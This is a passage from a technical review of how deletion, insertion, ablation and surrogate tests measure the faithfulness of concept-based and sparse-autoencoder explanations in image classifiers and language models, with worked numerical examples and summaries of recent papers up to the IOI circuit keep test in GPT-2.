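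ICE and CRAFT are two such methods. CRAFT ranks its concepts by Sobol indices, which estimate how much each concept contributes to the variation in the output when the coefficients vary.

### Painting over segments or zeroing coefficients

Ghorbani and colleagues defined two sets of concepts that correspond to the keep and remove tests. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set that is enough for the classifier to predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. For the keep test, the experimenter starts with an empty image and adds the segments of one concept at a time. For the remove test, the experimenter paints over those segments in the photograph, again one concept at a time. Adding or removing concepts in order of importance finds the fewest top-ranked concepts that achieve either result, but a different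 combination could be smaller.

ACE paints the segments grey, so it has the problems of constant pixel fills. A segment also contains more than its concept, so painting over a zebra's striped flank removes part of the animal's outline too. Any stripes that the clustering missed stay in the picture.

With NMF, the experimenter can delete or keep concepts without changing the photograph. Deleting a concept means setting its column of U to zero, rebuilding the activations, and running only the head on them. The head receives (U ⊙ M)Wᵀ, where M is a mask with zeros in the deleted columns and ones elsewhere. The keep test starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts in order of importance.

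*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) lists how the developers of five concept methods have run tests that delete or keep concepts. MCD and HU-MCD describe a concept by several directions, and CDISCO finds its directions by another kind of factorisation.

| Method | Where the concept is removed | How | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Image | Grey pixels | Accuracy |
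| MCD | Image | Inpainting | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Image | Masking that makes the network largely ignore the region | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Image | Grey pixels | Number of classes that lose more than 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Model weights | Zeros | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Activations | Zero coefficients | Raw score of the class |

### Deletion and insertion scores for concepts

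Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, turn both tests into scores based on accuracy. Let Accuracy_k be the share of images that the head still classifies correctly after the experimenter deletes the top k of r concepts. The deletion score is

C-Del = 1/(r + 1) · Σ (Accuracy₀ − Accuracy_k), summed over k = 1, …, r.

With four concepts, suppose accuracy starts at 1 and falls to 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. The score is then (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.64. This score measures the accuracy lost, so higher is better, unlike in the pixel deletion test, which measures the probability that remains.

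For insertion, Accuracy_k is the accuracy with only the top k concepts present, and the score is the area under that curve divided by r:

C-Ins = (1/r) · ∫ Accuracy_k dk, from 0 to r.

FACE is also the name of their extraction method. Ordinary NMF minimises only the difference between A and UWᵀ. FACE adds a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q),

where p and q are the class probabilities for the original and rebuilt activations. The KL divergence is 0 when the two agree and grows as they move apart, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

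Bhusal and colleagues extracted 25 concepts per class from two convolutional networks, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2. They used 10,000 correctly classified images from ten classes of ImageNet, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (everyday scenes) and 4,000 from CelebA (celebrity faces). They sorted the CelebA images into four classes by hair colour or hat. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Dataset and method | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion | MobileNetV2, insertion | MobileNetV2, deletion |
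|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.916 | 0.346 |
| ImageNet, CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| ImageNet, FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.974 | 0.882 |
| COCO, ICE | 0.883 | 0.632 | 0.906 | 0.485 |
| COCO, CRAFT | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.764 | 0.571 |
| COCO, FACE | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.905 |
| CelebA, ICE | 0.910 | 0.365 | 0.858 | 0.385 |
| CelebA, CRAFT | 0.953 | 0.604 | 0.960 | 0.592 |
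| CelebA, FACE | 0.971 | 0.635 | 0.978 | 0.649 |

FACE had the highest scores throughout. Neither score can reach 1 in practice. With 25 concepts, the deletion score is 25/26, or 0.962, if the classifier fails after the first deletion. The insertion score is 0.98 if accuracy rises from 0 to 1 with the first inserted concept. FACE's insertion scores are close to that limit, so a single concept was usually enough to restore the prediction. This is a weak test of the ranking, since all 25 concepts come from images of the same class and many of them may indicate that class.

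Bhusal and colleagues suggest that deletion scores are lower on CelebA because its four classes require fewer features. Part of the reason may be that a quarter of the images still get the correct label after every concept is deleted. All images then have an activation of zero, so the head assigns them all to the same class, which is correct for a quarter of them because the four classes are equally common.

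### What the factorisation leaves out

UWᵀ only approximates the activations, so rebuilding an activation from it can change the prediction before the experimenter deletes anything. Bhusal and colleagues showed this on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. When they rebuilt the ResNet-34 activations with CRAFT, only 40% of the COCO images of trains kept the right label, compared with all of them when they used FACE.

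The deletion score measures how far accuracy drops from the classifier's accuracy on the rebuilt activations. If that starting accuracy is 40%, the score stays below 0.39 even when the first deletion eliminates every remaining correct prediction. A low score can therefore come from either a poor factorisation or a poor ranking of the concepts.

A smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better predictions. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error of the three methods (0.296, against 0.497 for FACE) but the highest KL divergence (0.359, against 0.220 for FACE). A factorisation reduces its error most by reproducing the parts of an activation that vary most, and these may not be the parts that decide the class.

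It is less clear that the KL penalty explains FACE's lead. In one sweep over ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every setting from λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty has almost no influence, to λ = 10⁻⁵, the value Bhusal and colleagues used when varying the number of concepts. The divergence rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1. But when they replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference in raw class scores, the deletion score fell from 0.891 to 0.824, so the form of the penalty made some difference.

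The starting values of U and W mattered much more in a test on the class "golf". Random starting values gave a deletion score of 0.39, and starting values computed from the activations gave 0.92. The insertion score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. The classifier and photographs were the same in both cases, so the difference in deletion scores comes from the extraction method and not from a change in how the classifier recognises golf.

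### Concepts that overlap

Concept directions are rarely at right angles to one another, and deleting one can damage another. Take two concepts with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and an activation that contains two units of the first and one of the second:

h = 2·d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8).

The reading of an activation along a direction is their dot product. The reading of h along d₂ is 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2. This is more than the one unit of the second concept in h, because the first concept's direction partly points the same way as d₂.

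The experimenter can delete the first concept by subtracting its share, 2·d₁, or by projecting out d₁, which removes the whole reading of 2.6 along that direction.

| Operation | Resulting activation | Reading along d₁ | Reading along d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Subtract 2·d₁ | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Project out d₁ | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |

Subtraction leaves exactly one unit of the second concept. Projection also removes the part of the second concept that lies along d₁, so the reading along d₂ drops to 0.64. If a class score depended only on the reading along d₂, it would fall by 1.2 after subtraction and by 1.56 after projection, and the experimenter would attribute both drops to the first concept.

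Projection can also produce activations that the network never computes. Projecting d₂ out of h gives (2.6, 0.8) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96). The second value is negative, but NMF applies only to layers without negative activations. Subtraction avoids this in the example, but its result depends on whether the factorisation found the right coefficients. Subtracting d₁'s contribution also leaves a reading of 0.6 along d₁, so a later part of the network that reads that direction would still respond.

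In *Contrastive Concept Importance* (July 2026), Visser, Roberts and Hammer use both kinds of deletion to test explanations of why a classifier prefers one class to another, such as beagle to English foxhound. They measure the margin, which is the raw score for beagle minus the raw score for foxhound. Deleting a concept that raises both scores equally would lower the beagle score but leave the margin unchanged.

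They extracted ten concepts per class from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50. One intervention sets a concept's coefficient to zero and rebuilds the activation from the other concepts. Because this loses whatever the factorisation failed to capture, they added an intervention that projects the concept's direction out of the original activation:

a′ = a − ⟨a, w⟩ · w,

where a is the activation and w is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1.

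| Intervention | Effect on other concepts | What happens to the part NMF missed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the coefficient and rebuild | None | All of it is lost |
| Project out of the original activation | They lose any part that overlaps with w | Only the part along w is lost |
| Subtract the concept's share from the original activation | None | All of it stays |

Visser and colleagues don't test the combination in the last row, which would avoid both kinds of collateral damage if the coefficient is right.

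For beagle and foxhound, both interventions moved the margin in the direction the concept scores predicted. Across 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, projecting out the two highest-ranked concepts moved the margin further in the predicted direction than projecting out two random ones. This comparison used only projection, so it doesn't show how often the two interventions disagree. Visser and colleagues trust the order and direction of the effects more than their exact sizes, because the factorisation is lossy.

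### Concepts that are always on

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds the concepts into the classifier by inserting a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The classifier computes its output from the rewritten activation alone, so a deletion test removes only the chosen concepts and nothing else the classifier normally uses. The other layers have a special form that allows each class score to be split exactly into contributions from the concepts.

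Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested these contributions on eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes, deleting concepts from the most to the least important. In an early layer of a DenseNet-121, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. They initially present this as a sign that the contributions are faithful, but then find that the responsible concepts were a small set active on every image. They think these concepts represent the average activation, which the SAE needs for every reconstruction.

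Deleting an always-on concept breaks the classifier in much the same way for a zebra as for a teapot. The deletion shows that the classifier needs the concept, but reveals little about why it chose one class over another. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting the always-on concepts, the collapse disappeared. The researchers' contribution scores still ranked the remaining concepts better than Saliency or Sobol indices did, so the comparison held even though the original curve was misleading.

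Setting a concept's coefficient to zero causes much of the problem. If the coefficient is nearly the same on every image, replacing it with its average would change almost nothing, while replacing it with zero moves the activation far from its usual range.

The comparison with Sobol indices was also uneven. Because the SAEs had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used only four rounds of sampling per estimate, compared with 32 in CRAFT. Even four rounds took more than 32,000 runs per image.

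### Scores from different concept sets

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared all importance measures on the same concepts in the same layer. They argue that otherwise the result would also depend on the number of concepts and how importance is spread among them. FACE, CRAFT and ICE each extract their own concepts, so their deletion scores don't meet this condition.

Suppose a classifier changes its prediction once it loses more than half of its evidence for a class. One method puts 91% of the evidence into a single concept and 1% into each of nine others. Another spreads it equally over ten concepts. The first needs one deletion to change the prediction and the second needs six, so their deletion scores are 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 5/11 ≈ 0.45. Both methods rank their concepts correctly, so the scores differ only because the methods divided the evidence differently.

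The results for FACE are consistent with such an effect. Bhusal and colleagues also report a Gini index, which approaches 1 when a few concepts have nearly all the importance. The three factorisation methods rank in the same order on the Gini index as on the deletion score in all six combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, for example, the Gini index is 0.537 for ICE, 0.835 for CRAFT and 0.895 for FACE. People may prefer a concentrated explanation because it is shorter, but being shorter does not make it more faithful.

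### Completeness

A concept set is complete if it contains enough information to recover the classifier's predictions. This is a test of sufficiency for the whole set, whereas an insertion curve tests each stage of a ranking. Yeh and colleagues, who developed a method called ConceptSHAP, defined a completeness score that Kumar and Ahuja write as

(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of random guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of random guessing).

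If the classifier is 90% accurate, random guessing is 10% accurate and the concepts alone give 74% accuracy, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 64/80 = 0.8. To measure the accuracy from the concepts alone, the experimenter trains a small network that turns the concept readings back into activations, then runs the classifier's head on those activations.

The additional network makes the score hard to interpret, because it may fail to use information that the readings contain or may find information in them that no person could see. Kumar and Ahuja tried this score on a ResNet-50 classifier of 101 kinds of object. The recovered predictions matched the classifier's 9.0% of the time when the concepts were the directions of the head's own weights, and 97.6% of the time when they were random directions. The readings along the head's own weights are the class scores up to a fixed scale and offset,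 so the low figure must be due to the additional network and not to missing information.

### The argument for replacing deletion

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion cannot reliably measure faithfulness. They say that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that there is no particular reason to treat zero as "absent". Averaging over realistic alternatives would be more accurate, but it requires heavy computation over many dimensions. They also object that deletion can produce out-of-distribution activations, and cite work in which researchers exploited a model's behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs to hide its use of undesirable features from explanation methods.

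They propose testing an explanation with a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from the explanation. Nothing is deleted, and the surrogate and the classifier receive the same images. Their measure, SURF, predicts the raw score of class i as

ŷᵢ = Σ (importance of concept k for class i) × (amount of concept k in the image), summed over k.

If an image contains 2 units of stripes and 1 of grass, and their importances for "zebra" are 3 and 0.5, the surrogate predicts a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. If the classifier's score is 7, the error is 0.5. SURF averages these errors over all classes and separately compares the class probabilities. The formula is kept simple because people would have to do a similar calculation in their heads to get from the explanation to the prediction.

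Probability error ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1. On the 101-class task, with five concepts per class, it was 0.195 for an SAE, 0.384 for HU-MCD, 0.628 for ICE and 0.878 for CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

This conclusion depends on treating importance as a weight in a sum. CRAFT's Sobol indices measure shares of variation and were not designed to be multiplied by coefficients and added up. CRAFT's surrogate chose the same top class as the classifier for 90.6% of images despite its large probability error. Scores that put the classifier's top class first but were too close together would produce this pattern. But the close spacing can't be the whole explanation, because CRAFT's ranking of all 101 classes had a correlation of only 0.068 with the classifier's.

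Surrogates don't completely avoid unfamiliar inputs either. CRAFT and ICE extract the concepts for "zebra" from images of zebras, but SURF also uses those concepts to predict the zebra score of an image of a teapot. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the large errors.

A sanity check supports SURF. An explanation should score worse as more of it is replaced with random numbers. SURF passed, but an older measure based on rebuilding activations still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it ignores importances. The check was applied only to surrogate measures, so it doesn't show that deletion would have failed.

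Defenders of deletion can also answer the objection about unfamiliar activations when the head is linear, as in the ResNet-34 tests of FACE. Deleting a concept with coefficient u and direction w changes the raw score of a class by exactly −u times the dot product of w and the weights for that class, however unusual the resulting activation. The objection is stronger in earlier layers, where the rest of the network is non-linear, but SURF in its current form works only on the final linear layer. The objection about how to delete a concept still applies, because subtraction and projection give different results when concept directions overlap.

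A surrogate also can't distinguish concepts that always occur together. Suppose every test image of a zebra contains 2 units of stripes and 2 of grass, the other images contain neither, and the classifier's zebra score is 3 times the amount of stripes. An explanation that gives grass an importance of 3 and stripes an importance of 0 predicts every image's score exactly. Deletion reveals the mistake if the two directions don't overlap, because deleting grass leaves the zebra score at 6 while deleting stripes lowers it to 0.

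## Keeping or ablating sparse-autoencoder features in a language model

The classifier in *FaCT* runs entirely on its SAE's reconstructed activations. Researchers who study language models usually train an SAE on a finished model instead, and the model continues to use its original activations. The SAE reproduces these only approximately, so anyone who keeps or removes its features must also decide what to do with the reconstruction error.

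### The error term

Let h be the activation at one layer and one token position. The SAE turns h into a list of feature activations a, most of them zero, and then decodes the list into a vector:

decode(a) = b + Σ aⱼdⱼ,

where aⱼ is the activation of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, usually of length 1, and b is a fixed offset. The error term e is the difference between the original activation and the decoded one, so

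h = decode(a) + e.

Each test has two versions, because the experimenter can either add the reconstruction error e back after editing the features or drop it. When e is added back, any change in the output comes from the edit. Without e, the output can change before any feature is edited, as it can when NMF reconstructs an activation imperfectly.

| Test | What the later layers receive | Question |
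|---|---|---|
| Keep the top k features, retain e | decode(top k) + e | Can the model do without the other features if it still has everything the SAE missed? |
| Keep the top k features, drop e | decode(top k) | Are these k features enough by themselves? |
| Remove feature j, retain e | h − aⱼdⱼ | Does the original model need this feature? |
| Remove feature j, drop e | decode(a) − aⱼdⱼ | Does the model need this feature when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction? |

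Retaining the error term e can make a keep test too easy, because e may contain enough information to produce the output on its own. Running the model with e and no features shows how much of the score comes from e. If the experimenter drops e in a remove test, the result should be compared with the output on the full reconstruction. Comparing it with the original output would attribute the damage from dropping e to the removed feature.

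### The most active feature may not matter most

"Top k" can mean the features with the largest activations or the ones with the largest effects on the output. Suppose feature A has an activation of 10 and adds 0.1 to a score per unit of activation, while feature B has an activation of 2 and adds 2 per unit. A then contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 and B contributes 2 × 2 = 4. If the error term adds 1, the score is 6.

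| Features kept | Share of the score with e | Share of the score without e |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |

With k = 1, a keep test that selects features by activation keeps A and loses most of the score, while one that selects by effect keeps B. B also matters more in the remove test, where removing A with e retained leaves a score of 5 and removing B leaves 2.

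If both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, keeping A still reproduces the activation better than keeping B, because leaving out A shifts the vector by 10 and leaving out B shifts it by only 2. Training an SAE to minimise reconstruction error therefore does not favour B, even though B contributes four times as much to the score.

### When predictions survive on the top features alone

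In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) ran the strictest version of the keep test. At one layer of a language model, they kept the 64 most active features at each token, dropped the other features and the error term, and let the model continue. They used published SAEs and ordinary web text.

In Llama-3-8B, the result depended heavily on the layer. The table shows how often the model's top prediction stayed the same and its average loss in bits. The original loss is 5.29, and a uniform guess over the vocabulary would give 16.97. The losses are higher than usual because the calculation averages the model's probabilities equally with a uniform guess, which caps the loss.

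| Layer | Same top prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.72 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 15.15 |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.13 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.90 |
| 28 | 49.6% | 7.84 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 |

An early edit passes through more layers, which could amplify a small error. To separate this effect from reconstruction quality, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the edited and original runs immediately after the edit and after each later block. Edits at layers 4 and 8 caused noticeable distortion at once, and it grew sharply within one or two blocks. Edits at layers 24 to 30 caused little distortion, and it stayed nearly flat. Reconstruction quality and amplification therefore both contributed. GPT-2 Small showed much less variation between layers, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model and SAE.

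These results don't show whether the 64 features were the wrong ones, because the edit drops both the less active features and the error term, and either could contain information the model needed. The 64 features also change from token to token, and over the whole calibration text for layer 30, the selections covered 99.7% of the SAE's 131,072 features. The test therefore measures how well the SAE can replace the activation, not whether a short, fixed list of features explains a behaviour.

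The paper's main aim is a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's loss derived from the run on SAE features. Apart from corrections for the limited sample, the limit is

loss on the kept features + average change in loss + Δ × share of texts that need a feature outside the pool,

where the pool contains every feature selected on the calibration text and Δ is the range the loss can take, about 17 bits here. At layer 30, this gives 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049, or about 7.17 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess.

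That standard is low for a test of faithfulness. Layer 20 meets it with 450,000 text samples, even though the model changes its top prediction at almost two thirds of the tokens. Layers 4 to 16 cannot meet it with any number of samples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and don't say that individual features are meaningful or have particular effects.

In one of their examples, the model made a wrong prediction even though its features were sensible. The prompt said that no protein in a tray is insoluble and that catalase is one of the proteins, so the next word should have been "insoluble". At layer 24, one of the most active features pointed towards "dissolve" and "soluble", but the model predicted "a". On a similar prompt about a violinist, the features pointed towards "silent" and "quiet", and the model correctly predicted "silent".

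### Discovery scores and the effects of ablation

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which activations rise and fall with it across many prompts, then ablate or amplify those features to change the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether scores from this kind of search predict the effect of an edit. All their edits retain the error term, so their ablations are remove tests on the original model.

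One example resembles features A and B. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. FDFI, a feature-importance method, selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature was a quarter as large an edit, but it raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

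They compare discovery scores with a quantity they call intervention attribution. It multiplies the edit by the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to small changes in the activation, and averages over prompts:

α = average of (edit · gradient).

In the worked example, ablating A has an attribution of −10 × 0.1 = −1, and ablating B has −2 × 2 = −4. The sensitivity is constant there, so the attributions equal the real effects. In a language model, the sensitivity can change as the edit gets larger, so α is only an estimate.

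Observed activations alone can't generally determine α. Like the stripes and grass in the zebra example, two features that always occur together look equally important even if the output depends on only one of them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary prompts can't reveal how the model responds to an edit that moves the activation in a direction in which it never varies. Each of their groups of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, which can reveal variation in at most ten directions. The typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside those directions.

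To turn correlations into predictions, they fitted a linear probe, a regression of the output on a feature's activation at the final token. Its predictions can differ from α for three reasons:

- The output may respond differently to small changes around one prompt than it does to differences between prompts.
- Other activations may vary with the feature across prompts but stay fixed during the edit, or the edit may change tokens the probe doesn't read.
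- The size of the ablation may vary together with the model's sensitivity to it.

The probe reads only the token "speak". If a feature is active at "Turkey" but inactive at "speak", the probe predicts that ablating it will change nothing, even if the model uses that feature to choose the language.

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, and the probe in 17% to 35%. A prediction of no change also counted as a miss, so the probe didn't necessarily point the wrong way in most cases. Sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

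Attribution's advantage is partly by construction, because it uses the model's own gradients to estimate the same effect that the ablation measures. Attribution is still useful in practice, since it takes one backward pass per prompt instead of a separate run for every feature. As with the always-on concepts in *FaCT*, a large effect doesn't show that a feature is specific to the behaviour.

### Massive activations

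Some ablation effects come from how the SAE divides up an activation. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

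One study trained several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) per model from different random seeds and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when each was set to zero. It dropped the error term and correctly used the model with the full SAE as the reference. In GPT-2, removing a single feature could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 17%. The study counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 that would have had none among 50 random features.

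An SAE can build a large signal along PC1 from several features that each point only partly that way. Let PC1 be the first of three coordinates, and let the signal be (120, 0, 0). The SAE can write it as

100 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 100 × (0.6, −0.8, 0).

The second coordinates cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (60, −80, 0), which has half the signal and an added −80 in the second coordinate, which was zero. An SAE trained from another seed could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) equally well. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with both original features, so they don't count as matches.

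Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole features. Most of the damage therefore came from breaking the cancellation rather than from losing the PC1 signal. A feature may rank high in such a test because it was balancing another feature, even if neither represents anything the model uses separately. Retaining the error term wouldn't prevent this, because the experimenter subtracts the same vector in either case.

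Massive activations also make the error term look smaller than it is. If 99.9% of the variance lies along PC1 and the SAE reproduces that part perfectly, it can miss a third of the rest and still explain about 99.97% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. A researcher who relied on the total could drop the error term, believing it contained almost nothing.

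The proposed remedy is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing the activation with the new SAE's reconstruction also damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less. Excluding features aligned with PC1 from the ranking improved the matching similarly without retraining. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues likewise left always-on concepts out of their deletion test.

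The problem doesn't affect every model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 explains less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top features had matches. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share fell from 97% to 3% when Delisle and Tan excluded the first token, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. Guo and colleagues leave the first token out of their ablations, which may avoid much of the problem in models like Llama.

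### Does an ablation carry over to another SAE?

Two features can point in the same direction but respond to different inputs, so removing them can have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared these effects directly in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablates a feature the same way as in a language model, by subtracting its contribution at every token and leaving everything else in place, including the error term.

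The study has three settings, each with five SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each one with its closest counterpart in the other four, which made 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li ablated the two features separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output:

error = ‖change from the match − change from the original feature‖² / ‖change from the original feature‖²,

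with both squared lengths summed over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. This allows the two changes to differ by up to half the size of the original change.

Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features or used SAEs whose directions stayed random. Matching therefore finds real counterparts, but in the worst setting, 88% of the ablations had a noticeably different effect when repeated with the matched feature.

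Li also found a cheaper check that doesn't run the later layers. It applies the same formula to what the two features contribute at the edited layer, which gives

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how similarly the features activate across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Two features with identical directions and equal strengths (c = r = 1) but a ρ of 0.8 have an error of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is too high to pass the check. On the first set of test images, the check wrongly predicted the result for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any setting, compared with up to 3.4% for a rule that used only the features' directions.

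Under the same formula, two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 have an error of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, more than twice Li's limit, even if they activate on exactly the same tokens and have the most favourable ratio of strengths. A pair that barely counts as shared under Delisle and Tan's definition would therefore fail this check. Their matching rates measure how often similar directions recur, which doesn't establish how often an ablation would have the same effect.

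A failed match weakens the claim that the encoder itself has one definitive feature for a property, since another equally valid SAE may divide that property differently. It doesn't invalidate the original ablation, which still measurably changes the encoder.

### Dallas, Austin and a negative multiplier

Agarwal borrows the Dallas example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" for the same prompt. The paper's features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, while a transcoder predicts a block of neurons' output from its input. The transcoder also leaves an error, which the researchers include as separate nodes in their diagrams of the computation.

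They grouped features under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital", then inhibited one group at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" made the model name other state capitals, and inhibiting "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals. These effects fit a two-step process in which the model identifies the state and then its capital. But they inhibited features by multiplying the activations by a negative number, so, as in Agarwal's version, this isn't a plain removal.

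Multiplying an activation a by m changes it by (m − 1)a, so a multiplier of 0 subtracts a, −2 subtracts 3a, and −4 subtracts 5a. Suppose "Austin" has a score of 10, the runner-up has 6, and the "Texas" features contribute 3 to "Austin". Removing those features leaves "Austin" ahead, 7 to 6. Multiplying them by −2 lowers its score to 1, which changes the answer even though "Austin" still ranks first without the features. Transcoder activations are never negative in normal use, so a negative multiplier also gives the later layers inputs they don't normally receive.

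In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source tool for such experiments, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced the example in Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features, found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original activation. "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer with 30.3%. This is good evidence that the features influence which state's capital the model names. It isn't a remove test of "Texas", because the experiment reverses those features and also strongly activates the "California" features.

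Adding a California feature may even be enough by itself. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that steering the model with one produced "Sacramento". Negative steering of the "Texas" group produced "Albany", the capital of New York, and negative steering of the "capital" group produced "Texas". Lin considers these results strong evidence for the two-step process but not proof, and doesn't report how strong the edits were.

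Such reports can describe features as removed when they were actually reversed. In a caption, Hanna and colleagues describe the "Texas" features as ablated, but they multiplied them by −4. In another experiment, they write that they turned off the features for Spanish, but they multiplied those by −2. The model then continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

A remove test would set the "Texas" features to zero without adding any California features, retain the error term and measure the new probability of "Austin". The model might well still answer "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step process in Claude 3.5 Haiku coexists with a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". If either path is enough, as in the max model, removing the "Texas" features would change little even though the model uses them.

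## Ablating everything outside a circuit: indirect object identification in GPT-2

SAE features usually describe the activations at one layer, whereas a circuit can span the whole model. A keep test leaves the circuit's components alone and ablates everything else, called the complement. The most studied language-model circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence.

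### Heads, MLPs and the connections between them

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP is a block of neurons that, unlike attention, processes each token position separately. The components pass information through the residual stream, a running sum at each position. Every component takes the sum so far as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token.

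Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components. The residual stream is a sum, so each component receives a separate contribution from every earlier one, and each contribution is an edge. Ablating a node changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives.

The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. They measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

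Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John", the subject.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more classes detect the repetition in another way, one lowers the score of the correct name, and one backs up the name movers. The circuit also specifies the token positions at which each head matters. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the circuit uses only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

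### The keep test

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three steps:

1. Run the full model on an IOI prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit, and of the circuit's own heads at positions the circuit doesn't include.
3. Average both logit differences over many prompts and calculate what share of the original survives.

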